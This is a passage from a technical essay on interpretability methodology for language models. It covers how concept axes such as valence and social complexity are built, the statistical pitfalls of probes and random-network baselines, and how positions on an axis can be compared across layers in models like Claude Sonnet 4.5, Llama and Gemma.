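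In a stricter test, the researchers applied each of their 20 concept axes to the test stories for the other concepts. An axis scored 0.97 on average for its own concept and 0.83 for the other 19. On the urgency stories, axes built for other concepts averaged 0.97. These scores suggest that the axes have a great deal in common, although the study chose the better-scoring orientation for each axis, which pushes even unrelated axes above 0.5. A high score on an axis's own stories is therefore poor evidence that the axis is specific to its label. The researchers nevertheless conclude that their method finds a specific direction for each concept.

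An axis may correlate strongly with an outcome and still not stand out clearly from random directions. The same study examined 36 networks that classify emotions from brain recordings, and found a correlation of 0.885 between a network's accuracy and how strongly its features aligned with the valence axis. The usual calculation gives a p-value below $10^{-11}$. But when 1,000 random directions were used in place of the valence axis, the correlations ranged from −0.95 to +0.95, and about 6.5 per cent were at least as high as the real one. The analysis used averages for only nine emotions, which varied in few dimensions, so many directions gave strong correlations by chance, and the usual p-value does not account for this.

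### Structure in untrained networks

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that appeared to respond. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment on BERT, a 2018 language model, with all its weights set at random. The researchers averaged the hidden states of 300 film-review sentences and computed their principal components at every layer. Some components correlated with sentiment at the 5 per cent level, but about 30 in 600 such tests would pass by chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes this kind of result.

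The same paper warns of a harder case, in which an effect is large compared with chance but not with an untrained network. This can happen because an untrained network still gives each word its own random vector and uses the same vector every time the word occurs. Let $r_w$ be the vector for word $w$, of length one, and let $f_w$ be the share of a text's tokens that are $w$. Before the first layer, the average hidden state of the text is

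$$\bar h = \sum_w f_w\, r_w \qquad\text{so that}\qquad r_w \cdot \bar h \approx f_w$$

The approximation holds because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two such vectors is typically about 0.016. A linear probe can therefore recover how often each word occurs, and word frequencies predict sentiment quite well. Layers with random weights add to the residual stream but don't necessarily erase this information.

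*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence for this account. The researchers studied sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions and rebuild each hidden state from a few of them. In a standard test, a language model describes when a direction is active, and the description is scored on how well it identifies the tokens that activate it. In Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters, directions from randomised networks often scored about as well as those from trained ones. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers gave a word a fresh random vector each time it occurred, so the consistent link between a word and its vector was enough to produce apparently meaningful directions.

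They also found a difference that the standard scores had missed. In the randomised networks, most directions responded to only one or a few distinct tokens at every depth, while in the trained networks, directions in later layers responded to a wider range. The matching test for a concept axis is whether it works on texts that express the concept in words absent from the examples used to build it, and whether it works better on those texts in the trained model than in the untrained one.

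### Few texts, many dimensions and many layers

A probe can separate almost any small collection of texts perfectly. Give each text $i$ a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1. The probe makes no errors if it solves

$$w \cdot h_i + b = y_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

These $n$ equations have $d + 1$ unknowns, $b$ and the $d$ entries of $w$, so a solution almost always exists when $n \le d + 1$. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a probe can fit any labelling of 4,097 texts, including one made by tossing a coin.

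A difference of means is less flexible but has the same weakness. Take two groups of $m$ texts from one source, so that there is no real difference between them. On the axis computed from these same texts, the distance between the group averages will typically be

$$\sqrt{\frac{2k}{m}} \quad\text{standard deviations, with}\quad k = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along principal component $j$. The number $k$ measures how many dimensions the states effectively use, which is usually far fewer than 4,096. With $k = 50$ and 100 texts per group, the gap is one standard deviation and the score is 0.76, from noise alone. On new texts the expected score is 0.5.

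Testing on held-out texts solves this problem, but choosing a layer can bring it back. Researchers often compute a held-out score at every layer and report the best. Suppose that the true score is 0.5 everywhere. The best score will still be above 0.5, by an amount that depends on the number of test texts and on how many layers vary independently:

| Test texts per group | Typical error at one layer | Expected best of 5 independent layers | Expected best of 32 independent layers |
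|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 150 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The 32 layers of a real model are not independent, so they behave more like a smaller number of independent layers. The inflation matters most for weak axes, since a score of 0.98 cannot rise much.

The remedy is to build the axis on one set of texts, choose the layer on a second and compute the reported score on a third. Tagliabue and colleagues chose their layer on held-out parts of the data and report that they used no sentence both to choose the layer and to score it. In another part of his paper, on predicting the locations of places, Barenholtz chose the layer using only the training data.

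Researchers make the same choice when they pick out the layer where two curves in a trajectory plot are furthest apart. To account for this, they can shuffle the labels, rebuild the axes and record the largest gap at any layer. After 1,000 repetitions, the largest gap with the real labels should exceed at least 95 per cent of the gaps recorded with shuffled labels. Each repetition has to redo every step that used the labels, otherwise the shuffled gaps will be too small.

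### Testing an axis for social complexity

Suppose a researcher has built an axis for social complexity by contrasting stories about families and workplaces with stories about people alone. The complex stories will probably be longer and contain more names, pronouns and dialogue. They will also contain more bad events, because stories in which several people hold conflicting beliefs are often about quarrels.

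The first check, which doesn't require a language model, is to give a classifier only the text length, the number of names, the number of pronouns and the share of quoted speech. It should be unable to tell the two groups of examples apart. If it scores 0.9, the researcher needs better examples. The researcher can then use matched controls to test the confounds one at a time: a crowded platform where nobody interacts, a long account of a solitary walk, a dialogue in which one person reads an order number to another, and a lone hiker with a broken leg. All of these should lie near the simple end of the axis.

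Nearly identical sentences can help test whether an axis measures beliefs about beliefs or only grammar. "Ines knows that Omar knows that she is leaving" describes a belief about a belief. Replacing the first "that" with "and" gives "Ines knows and Omar knows that she is leaving", which describes two people who know the same fact. The replacement also simplifies the grammar, so the researcher should also make it in a sentence without people, such as changing "Signs show that maps show that roads are closed" to "Signs show and maps show that roads are closed". The reading along the axis will change about equally in both pairs if the axis measures grammar, but should change much more in the first pair if it measures beliefs about beliefs.

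Negative events need a larger design, because a whole story can be good or bad. The researcher writes texts for all four combinations of valence and social complexity, for example:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Complex | Mia pretended not to know that Jon and Eve had planned a party for her. | Mia pretended not to know that Jon and Eve had spread a rumour about her. |
| Simple | Mia, Jon and Eve each found a ripe peach in the sunny garden that day. | Mia, Jon and Eve each found a dead rat in the flooded cellar that day. |

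All four sentences have 15 words and the same three names. The complex ones still have a pronoun and a nested clause that the simple ones lack, so the full set should include simple texts with those features too.

Let $\bar x_{CP}$ be the average position of the complex positive texts, and name the other three averages in the same way. Three quantities summarise the result:

$$\text{complexity effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar x_{CP} + \bar x_{CN} - \bar x_{SP} - \bar x_{SN}\right)$$

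$$\text{valence effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar x_{CP} + \bar x_{SP} - \bar x_{CN} - \bar x_{SN}\right)$$

$$\text{interaction} = \left(\bar x_{CP} - \bar x_{SP}\right) - \left(\bar x_{CN} - \bar x_{SN}\right)$$

The interaction is the complexity gap among positive texts minus the gap among negative ones. Here are invented results for three axes that all carry the label "social complexity":

| What the axis really measures | Complex positive | Simple positive | Complex negative | Simple negative | Complexity effect | Valence effect | Interaction |
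|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social complexity | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Negative valence | 1.1 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Conflict between people | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

A researcher who compared only family feuds with pleasant afternoons spent alone would see similar gaps on all three axes (2.2, 2.1 and 2.0) and could not tell the axes apart.

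If the axis shows no gap between complex and simple texts among the positive ones, its label is wrong, however well it separates negative texts such as those about feuds. It would, for example, score a text about a surprise party as no more complex than one about a peach. A large valence effect is less damaging if the gap is clear among both positive and negative texts. The axis would then mix two concepts, and its positions would be comparable only between texts of similar valence. The researcher should set the smallest acceptable gap before looking at the results.

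Estimating the interaction as precisely as the two main effects takes four times as many texts. If positions within each cell have standard deviation $\sigma$ and each cell has $m$ texts, the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$ for each main effect and $2\sigma/\sqrt{m}$ for the interaction.

People should also rate all the texts for both properties before the model reads them. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that processes images and text, relied on fearful pictures being more arousing than sad ones. But in the annotations for its 1,766 images, average arousal was lower for fear (3.41) than for sadness (3.75), so the planned comparison could not separate arousal from negative valence. The same problem could easily arise here if readers found the rumour much worse than the dead rat. The complex texts would then be more extreme in valence than the simple ones, and an axis that measured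 only valence could produce an interaction that looked like a response to conflict.

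## Can positions on an axis be compared between layers?

If a text moves from position 2 on a valence axis after layer 8 to position 6 after layer 24, that doesn't mean it has become three times as positive. Between the two layers, hidden states usually grow longer and spread further apart, and the direction that best separates positive from negative texts turns. Each of these changes can alter the text's trajectory, so a comparison between layers has to account for all three. Comparisons within a single layer are unaffected because all the texts share one axis and one scale.

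### Longer states and wider spreads

When a layer adds an update $\Delta$ to a hidden state $h$, the squared length becomes

$$\lVert h + \Delta\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 + 2\,h\cdot\Delta + \lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

The last term is always positive, so the state gets longer unless the update points against the state strongly enough to cancel that term. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) tracked the last token's state through Llama 3.1 8B for 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Most coordinates started small and grew with depth, usually keeping their sign. The states changed fastest in the final third of the model.

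This growth affects the plotted positions more than the computation. In models like Llama, a normalisation step rescales the state before each block processes it. If a state tripled in length but kept its direction, the next block would receive the same input, yet the state's position on every axis would triple.

The spread of the states changes too. The table compares positive and negative texts at an early layer with two possible later layers. (The last column assumes bell-shaped groups.)

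| Layer | Gap between group averages | Spread within each group | Gap divided by spread | Texts on the correct side of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 98% |
| Later, all states three times as long | 6 | 1.5 | 4 | 98% |
| Later, spread six times as wide | 6 | 3 | 2 | 84% |

The raw gap triples in both later cases, but the standardised gap (the raw gap divided by the spread) stays at 4 in one and falls to 2 in the other. A plot of average positions would look the same for both.

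A hobby project on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, is an example of the second case. It used 40 pairs of prompts that suggest fear or calm without naming an emotion, such as standing at the edge of a rooftop or of a meadow, and computed a difference of means at each of the 12 layers. At the last layer, the calm prompts averaged −49 and the fearful ones about +8, a gap of 57. But the standardised gap peaked at layer 7 and then declined, because the spread grew faster than the raw gap.

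The project reported standardised gaps between 1.50 and 1.86, along with no overlap at all between the held-out groups at any layer. These results fit together badly. With a gap of 1.86, about one prompt in six should fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. One possible explanation is that the author divided by the spread of all the prompts together. For two groups of equal size, with a gap $g$ and a spread $s$ within each group, that overall spread is

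$$\sqrt{s^2 + g^2/4}$$

The standard deviation of both groups pooled together includes the gap between them, so for groups of equal size, the gap divided by it can never exceed 2, however well the groups separate. In the table above, the standardised gaps of 4 and 2 would become 1.79 and 1.41, hiding most of the decline. The gap should therefore be divided by the spread within each group.

It also matters in which directions one measures the spread. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tracks concepts through 35 models with a separation score

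$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \bar h^{+}_l - \bar h^{-}_l\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^{+}_l + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma^{-}_l\right)}}$$

The traces add up the variance within each group across every dimension of the hidden state. This is stable and easy to compute, but Henry acknowledges that two layers with the same score can differ in how well their groups separate, because a few coordinates can dominate the total. An outlier coordinate that appears at some layer would lower the score there even if nothing had changed along the axis. The location of a peak can also be fragile. For credibility in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the highest score is at layer 29 in the paper's first version and at layer 45 in the second, which uses a rebuilt set of examples.

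A third option is to divide the position by the average length of the hidden states at that layer. Sofroniew and colleagues use this unit for the strength of their steering vectors, so a strength of 0.5 is half the average length of a state at the layer they steer. A position in this unit measures how much of the state lies along the axis. This is close to what the next block receives after normalisation, but it doesn't measure how well the axis separates texts.

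### A fixed axis and a refitted one

Standardising doesn't help if the concept's direction changes between layers. A researcher can keep one axis for all layers or refit it at each layer from the same examples, and the two choices can give opposite results.

Let $d_l$ be the difference between the average positive and the average negative state at layer $l$. On an axis refitted as a difference of means, the gap between the groups is the length of $d_l$. On an axis fixed at layer $k$, the gap is

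$$\lVert d_l\rVert \cos\theta_{kl}$$

where $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between $d_k$ and $d_l$. Suppose the difference grows in length from 2 to 4 while turning by 73 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.285. The refitted axis shows the gap doubling to 4, and the fixed axis shows it falling to 1.14. Both numbers are correct. The groups have moved further apart, mostly in directions that the fixed axis doesn't measure.

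The cosine between the fixed axis and a layer's own axis equals 1 at the layer that supplied the fixed axis and is usually smaller elsewhere, which raises the curve near that layer. If the axis came from layer 20, a peak around layer 20 may therefore reflect the choice of axis. Repeating the plot with axes from an early, a middle and a late layer helps check for this.

When an axis is refitted at each layer, the gap between the two groups is a length, so it can never be negative on the examples used to fit the axis. The curve therefore can't show the two groups changing places. Held-out texts solve this problem because their gap can be negative, and a researcher needs them anyway to guard against chance differences.

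### Movement of the ruler

On a fixed axis, each step of the trajectory equals the projection of the layer's update. With refitted axes a second term appears. Write $u_l$ for the unit vector along the axis at layer $l$. Adding and subtracting $u_{l+1}\cdot h_l$ gives

$$u_{l+1}\cdot h_{l+1} - u_l\cdot h_l = u_{l+1}\cdot\left(h_{l+1}-h_l\right) + \left(u_{l+1}-u_l\right)\cdot h_l$$

The first term on the right is the layer's update, measured along the new axis. The second term is the change in the axis times the old state, and it can be large even if the layer adds nothing to the state.

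In the earlier toy example, an update of (−1, 2) raised the position of the state (2, 1) from 2 to 3 on the fixed axis (0.6, 0.8). If the refitted axis is (0.8, 0.6), the new position is 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6, a rise of only 0.6. Of this rise, the update contributes −0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4 and the change in axis contributes (0.2, −0.2) · (2, 1) = 0.2.

Even this division is partly a convention. One could equally measure the update along the old axis and multiply the change in the axis by the new state:

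$$u_{l+1}\cdot h_{l+1} - u_l\cdot h_l = u_l\cdot\left(h_{l+1}-h_l\right) + \left(u_{l+1}-u_l\right)\cdot h_{l+1}$$

In the example, the update now contributes 1 and the change of axis contributes −0.4. The sum is still 0.6, but the contribution from the change of axis has switched sign. When the axis turns a lot from one layer to the next, there is no unique way to determine how much of a step came from the layer's update. A curve plotted with an axis refitted at each layer is therefore a poor guide to which layers write the concept into the residual stream.

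The ruler term causes the most trouble when all hidden states share a large common vector $\mu$, because it then contains $(u_{l+1}-u_l)\cdot\mu$, which is the same for every text. If $\mu$ has length 100 and the axis turns so that its component along $\mu$ rises by 0.05, every text's position shifts by 5, more than twice the gap of 2 between the groups in the early layer above. This shift does not change the gaps between texts, but it distorts each text's trajectory across layers.

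A set of reference texts takes care of both the common vector and the growing spread. At each layer, the researcher measures the average position $m_l$ and the standard deviation $s_l$ of the reference texts along that layer's axis and plots

$$z_l = \frac{u_l\cdot h_l - m_l}{s_l}$$

A standardized score of 1.5 at two layers means that the text lies 1.5 standard deviations above the average reference text at both. The score depends on the choice of reference texts and does not measure absolute amounts.

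### Arbitrary signs and swapped components

Comparing principal components between layers adds a problem with sign. If $p$ is the direction of greatest variance, so is $-p$, and software returns either more or less arbitrarily. A valence component may have happiness at its positive end at layer 11 and at its negative end at layer 12, which makes the plotted curve zigzag through zero. Flipping components so that a chosen emotion is always on the positive side removes the zigzag.

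A difference of means has no such ambiguity, because it always points from the negative examples to the positive ones. A cosine of −1 with the previous layer's axis would mean that the two groups had swapped ends, which is the largest change a fixed axis could show. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) takes the absolute value of every cosine, so it counts a complete reversal as no change in direction. This is reasonable for finding which line the concept lies on, but plotting a trajectory also requires the sign.

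The order of the components can also change, since they are ranked by variance. If valence has variance 5 and arousal 4 at one layer, and 4.5 and 5 at the next, the first component switches from valence to arousal even though neither direction has changed. When two variances are nearly equal, the components may also be mixtures of the two concepts. This probably explains why arousal in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is spread over the second and third components at some layers. A researcher can match components between layers by their cosines, or compare the whole plane that two components span. An axis fitted to valence labels avoids the problem.

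### How far do concept directions turn?

In 2023, an informal experiment with Llama 2 7B computed difference-of-means vectors for traits such as short-sightedness at each of the model's 32 layers. From around layer 11 onward, vectors from neighbouring layers resembled each other and changed smoothly, but in earlier layers they did not. This suggested that the same axis could be used for several layers, as long as they were not too early.

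*Geometric Evolution Maps* is a much larger test, covering 17 concepts (including sentiment, negation and sarcasm) in 29 base models. For each concept, Henry used about 250 pairs of sentences, one with the concept and one without, and took the difference of means at the last token as the concept's direction after every layer. He divided each model into regions at the low points of the concept's separation score, which gave about 2.2 regions per concept, and compared the direction at the start of a region with the direction at its end. The average cosine was 0.285. It was below 0.5 in 91.5 per cent of the 493 combinations of concept and model, and below 0.1 in 15.4 per cent.

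Noise in the estimates would lower these cosines even if the true direction stood still. Henry measured the noise with a split-half test at a single layer. The cosine between the two halves averaged 0.970 in seven models, though it was only 0.760 in Gemma 2 2B. He took this measurement at the layers where the concept separates best, and he points out that directions at the start of a region are noisier. How much this matters is easy to estimate. If $r$ is the cosine between the two halves, the full set of examples has reliability $R = 2r/(1+r)$, and for independent errors the corrected cosine is about

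$$\frac{\text{measured cosine}}{\sqrt{R_{\text{start}}\,R_{\text{end}}}}$$

Even if agreement between the halves were as low as 0.5 at the start of a region, the average would rise only from 0.285 to about 0.35, so the turn is too large to be due to noise.

The exact figure depends on how one draws the regions, since a direction can turn further over a longer region. The fastest turn within a single layer depends much less on how they are drawn. Its average corresponds to a cosine of 0.62, or about 52 degrees.

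Henry describes the directions as settling once a region ends. His numbers show them slowing down. Within regions, the average cosine from one layer to the next was about 0.7. Across the boundary at the end of a region it was 0.906, but in 493 of the 1,091 cases the region ended at the model's last layer, and the calculation compared that layer with itself. Without those cases the average is 0.828, so the typical turn falls from about 45 degrees per layer to about 34. Henry did not measure whether a settled direction lasts until the output. (Whether the settled layer is a better place to intervene is a separate question.)

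*The Concept Allocation Zone* compares directions from layers that are further apart. In 34 cases, the separation score had one peak in the shallow layers and another in the deep ones. The cosine between the directions at the two peaks, averaged by concept, ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. The paper's first version described an abrupt transition from one encoding to another. The second version, from August 2026, withdraws that claim because the direction did not reliably turn quickly at the low points between peaks. It leaves open whether a model holds two separate representations of a concept or one that turns gradually.

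The direction that separates two groups can turn between layers while the old difference between them remains. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so the old difference stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Suppose the difference has length 1 at the start of a region, and the region's layers add a new difference at right angles to it, 3.4 times as long. The combined difference has a cosine of about 0.28 with the old direction, but the gap on an axis fixed at the start of the region is still 1. If that gap fell towards zero, some layer would have cancelled the old difference. A raw fixed-axis plot can distinguish these cases, but the cosines alone can't.

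High similarity between successive hidden states does not guarantee that a concept axis stays valid from one layer to the next. Fernando and Guitchounts recorded each coordinate of the residual stream before every attention block and every MLP block, and correlated its values over the 1,000 samples between successive recordings. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the early layers and rose with depth. But a single concept accounts for only a small part of the differences between texts. If it made up 5 per cent of a coordinate's variance, and a layer replaced that part completely while leaving the rest alone, the correlation would still be 0.95. Small changes also add up. If the changes are independent, twenty steps with a correlation of 0.95 each leave a correlation of only 0.36 between the first state and the last.

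### A stable arrangement of turning vectors

The relations between concepts seem to change much less between layers than their directions do. Sofroniew and colleagues took 14 evenly spaced layers from the central part of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and computed the cosine between every pair of their 171 emotion vectors at each layer. This gave one table of cosines per layer, in which, for example, fear is close to anxiety and far from joy. They compared the tables and found that the arrangement was fairly stable through most of these layers, particularly from the early-middle ones onwards. However, the vectors at every layer came from the same stories, so any quirks of those stories would appear at every layer and add to the apparent stability.

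Reichman and colleagues compared the order of nine emotions along each principal component between layers of Llama 3.1 8B, allowing for components that had flipped. The rank correlation averaged 0.87 for the first component, 0.83 for the second and 0.80 for the third. With a set of human-written comments that has nearly three times as many emotion labels, the figures were 0.92, 0.74 and 0.73. Allowing for flips raises the correlation expected by chance. If it means choosing whichever orientation agrees better, two unrelated orders of nine emotions would average about 0.28 instead of 0, which is still far below the observed values.

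An arrangement can stay the same while every vector in it turns. If a rotation $R$ acts on all the vectors between two layers, then

$$(Rv)\cdot(Rw) = v\cdot w$$

for any two of them, so no length or cosine within the set changes. For example, let joy be (1, 0), delight (0.8, 0.6) and grief (−1, 0). After a quarter turn they are (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0, −1). Joy and delight still have a cosine of 0.8, and joy and grief are still opposites, but each emotion is now perpendicular to its own earlier vector. An axis fixed along the old joy vector would put joy at zero.

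Something like a rotation between layers probably reconciles the two sets of findings, although real layers don't apply an exact rotation, and Henry studied different models and concepts from Sofroniew and colleagues. Researchers can compare the order of emotions between layers with some confidence if they refit the axis at each layer. They still need to standardise the numerical positions before comparing them, and an axis kept fixed may fail within a few layers.

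### Carrying a direction from one layer to another

If directions turn between layers, one could try to calculate where a direction at one layer ends up at another. The logit lens of 2020, the earliest method of this kind, skips that calculation. It applies the model's unembedding directly to an intermediate hidden state, as if the remaining layers did nothing, and shows which words score highest. This works reasonably well near the end of a model and badly near the beginning. The tuned lens of 2023 trains a separate map for each layer so that the result matches the model's final prediction.

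Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a third method, the Jacobian lens, and applies it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and choose a layer $l$ and a token position $t$.
2. Compute how a tiny change in each entry of the hidden state there would change each entry of the final-layer state at $t$ and at every later position $t'$. For each $t'$, these derivatives form a square matrix called a Jacobian.
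3. Average the matrices over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts resembling the model's training text.
4. Multiply a hidden state by the averaged matrix, then apply the model's usual final normalisation and its unembedding matrix $W_U$.

In symbols,

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)\right)$$

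where the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranking of all the words in the vocabulary by how strongly a state like this one tends to make the model say them, now or later. The averaging matters because the derivatives for a single prompt also reflect the particular use that the model makes of a concept in that prompt. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_l$ is the identity matrix.

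In two dimensions, suppose later layers on average copy half of the second coordinate into the first, so that

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose a word's final-layer direction is $w = (1, 0)$. For the state (2, 1), $Jh = (2.5, 1)$ and the word scores 2.5, before normalisation. The logit lens would give 2, because it misses what the later layers will copy. The same score comes from an axis at the earlier layer, since

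$$w\cdot(Jh) = (J^{\top}w)\cdot h$$

and $J^{\top}w = (1, 0.5)$. The matrix has carried the final-layer direction back to layer $l$.

A valence axis could be built this way for every layer, with $w$ set to the unembedding vector for "good" minus the one for "bad". The axes would point in different directions, but positions along them would share a unit, the estimated contribution to the final score of "good" relative to "bad". The axes must keep their natural lengths, because scaling them to length one would remove the shared unit. This method comes closer than any other here to making raw numbers comparable between layers.

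The common unit depends on the lens's assumptions that effects are proportional to the size of the change and that an average over contexts is informative about the text at hand. The lens covers only concepts that match a single token in the vocabulary. In roughly the first third of the model, its readings are noise, and the researchers can't rule out that early layers contain information of this kind that the lens fails to detect. In the last few layers, it mostly shows the next word. Comparing how the lens vectors are arranged in different layers reveals the same three blocks, so comparisons between layers are safest within the long middle block.

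A lens axis also measures something different from a difference-of-means axis. The researchers built vectors for various concepts by contrasting prompts, then approximated each with a combination of 16 lens vectors. The combination accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance of a typical concept vector. A valence curve from the lens would show how disposed the model is to say "good", and could look quite different from a curve based on positive and negative texts. A comment in the discussion of *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes the lens as a technique for finding a model's variables, not how the model computes them, and this limitation applies to every curve in this section.

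### Choosing a plot

The right plot depends on the question:

| Question | Plot |
|---|---|
| Which layers push texts along one particular direction? | Raw position on a fixed axis, repeated with axes from several layers |
| At which layers can one tell the two groups apart? | Gap between held-out groups on refitted axes, divided by the spread within groups |
| Does the concept's direction turn? | Signed cosine between the axes of every pair of layers, next to the cosine between split halves at each layer |
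| Is this text more positive than most, and does that change with depth? | Position relative to reference texts, $z_l$ |
| Do several concepts keep their relations to one another? | Similarity between the layers' tables of pairwise cosines |
| How inclined is the model to use a given word? | Jacobian lens score, from about a third of the way through the model |
| Which of two interpretations is the state closer to? | Share of the way from one reference state to the other |

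The last method takes two reference states at every layer, $h_A$ and $h_B$, and computes

$$\frac{(h-h_B)\cdot(h_A-h_B)}{\lVert h_A-h_B\rVert^2}$$

This share is 0 at $h_B$ and 1 at $h_A$ in every layer, so the endpoints stay fixed even if the states grow or the line between them turns. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses it to study ambiguity. The researchers mixed the input vectors of two country names and placed the mixture at the end of sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In the early layers, the share followed the proportions of the mixture fairly smoothly. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. A raw trajectory would have shown this less clearly, because the distance between the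 two pure states also varies from layer to layer.

Comparing two plots often resolves an ambiguity in one of them. If the raw gap on a fixed axis triples while the standardised gap stays level, the hidden state vectors have probably just become longer. If the gap on a fixed axis shrinks while held-out texts remain well separated on refitted axes, the concept's direction has changed and the fixed axis no longer suits the later layers. If the curves of all texts, including neutral ones, jump by the same amount at one layer, the common vector is the likely cause, and the jump is not evidence about valence.

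## What have measurements from layer to layer found?

The clearest findings come from pairs of texts that differ by only a word or two. In four such comparisons on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found that context changes a token's position on an emotion vector mostly in later layers. The layer where valence first appears is much less settled, because it varies between models and depends on how researchers measure it.

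### Four comparisons at single tokens

Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over stories to compute their emotion vectors, but they took these readings at single tokens. In the first comparison, a user married for ten years writes that things have been really hard lately, or really good, and then announces an anniversary party with close friends and live music. Only the word "hard" or "good" differs. At that word, the gap between the two versions on the "happy" vector is largest in early layers. At the words about the party, which are the same in both versions, the gap is almost zero in early layers but appears in late layers. It is largest at "throwing", small over the rest of the sentence, and large again at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply.

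The colon seems to reflect the coming reply more than the user's mood. In a separate test with eight prompts, positions on the emotion vectors at the colon correlated at 0.87 with their average over the first 20 tokens of the reply, compared with 0.59 for positions at the punctuation mark ending the user's message.

The second comparison uses the Tylenol prompts described earlier, with a dose of 1,000 or 8,000 mg. At the digit, early layers show no systematic difference between the doses. In late layers, the position on the "terrified" vector is higher for the dangerous dose, and the gap is largest at the colon. The digit comes before the unit and the drug name, so the model can identify this danger only at later tokens.

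To test negation, the researchers compared a statement in which the user is feeling an emotion with one in which the user is not. At the emotion word, both versions score high on the matching emotion vector in early layers. By the late layers, the negated version drops to near zero while the other stays high. At "now", the last word of the user's statement, the two versions already differ in early layers. "Now" has no emotional meaning of its own, so attention must have brought information there from earlier words within a few layers. This early difference doesn't fit well with the researchers' summary that early layers encode the emotional tone of words regardless of context.

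The last comparison uses 16 texts, each of which describes two people feeling different emotions and then mentions both people again. At each emotion word, the position on the matching vector is high from the early layers onwards. At a later mention, such as "her" for a friend who is calm, the position on the "calm" vector is low in early layers and rises in later ones, while the position on the vector for the other person's emotion stays low.

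### Why a pair is easier to interpret than a single curve

A curve for the "hard" prompt alone would reflect the growing length of the hidden states, any turning of the axis and whatever drift all texts share. Subtracting the curve for the "good" prompt at the same token removes everything that the two have in common. For token $t$ and layer $l$, the difference is

$$D_l(t) = u_l \cdot \left(h_l^{\text{good}}(t) - h_l^{\text{hard}}(t)\right)$$

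The difference between the two versions is exactly zero at every layer for tokens before the changed word. At a later token that both versions share, such as "party", the difference is zero before the first layer because both states start from the same token vector. Since MLP blocks work on one token at a time, any difference at "party" must have arrived through an attention block, either directly from the changed word or through a token in between, a conclusion that a curve from one version alone can't support.

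The difference still depends on the length of the state vectors, so it needs standardising before it is compared between layers. Growth in length alone can't explain the party result, because the gap is largest in early layers at the changed word but in late layers at the identical words. The dose result includes no similar comparison that would rule out growth alone as the explanation.

The party and dose results each come from a single prompt, so they don't show how much the pattern varies. Repeating the comparison with a hundred different openings would take little compute. The negation pair is also not perfectly matched, because "not" makes one version longer.

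Averaging over the whole prompt could hide the pattern. If one token in a 40-token prompt differs by 8 units in an early layer, and 20 tokens differ by 0.4 units each in a late layer, the averages differ by 0.2 units in both layers.

### Two models with opposite curves

Averages over stories can show how well a model's layers separate positive from negative emotions overall. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* used them to compare two small models, Google's Gemma-4-E4B, which has 42 layers, and Apertus-8B, which has 32 layers and public training data. Each model wrote nine stories for each of 171 emotions, and both models then processed both sets of stories. The researchers averaged the hidden states over each story, computed one vector per emotion and extracted principal components at every layer. The table shows how strongly the first component correlated with human valence ratings at a few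 layers.

| Model | Stories by | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 17 | Layer 21 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

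In Gemma, the correlation for valence peaks early and collapses within one layer. In Apertus, it stays close to zero for the first half of the network, then passes 0.60 between layers 20 and 22, about 63 per cent of the way through.

The researchers checked whether the whole arrangement of Gemma's 171 emotion vectors had changed at the collapse. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the arrangements at two layers, ignoring rotation and overall scale, and equals 1 if they match. CKA was at least 0.73 between any two layers and changed smoothly with depth. The researchers conclude that no global reorganisation caused the collapse and that Gemma preserves valence information.

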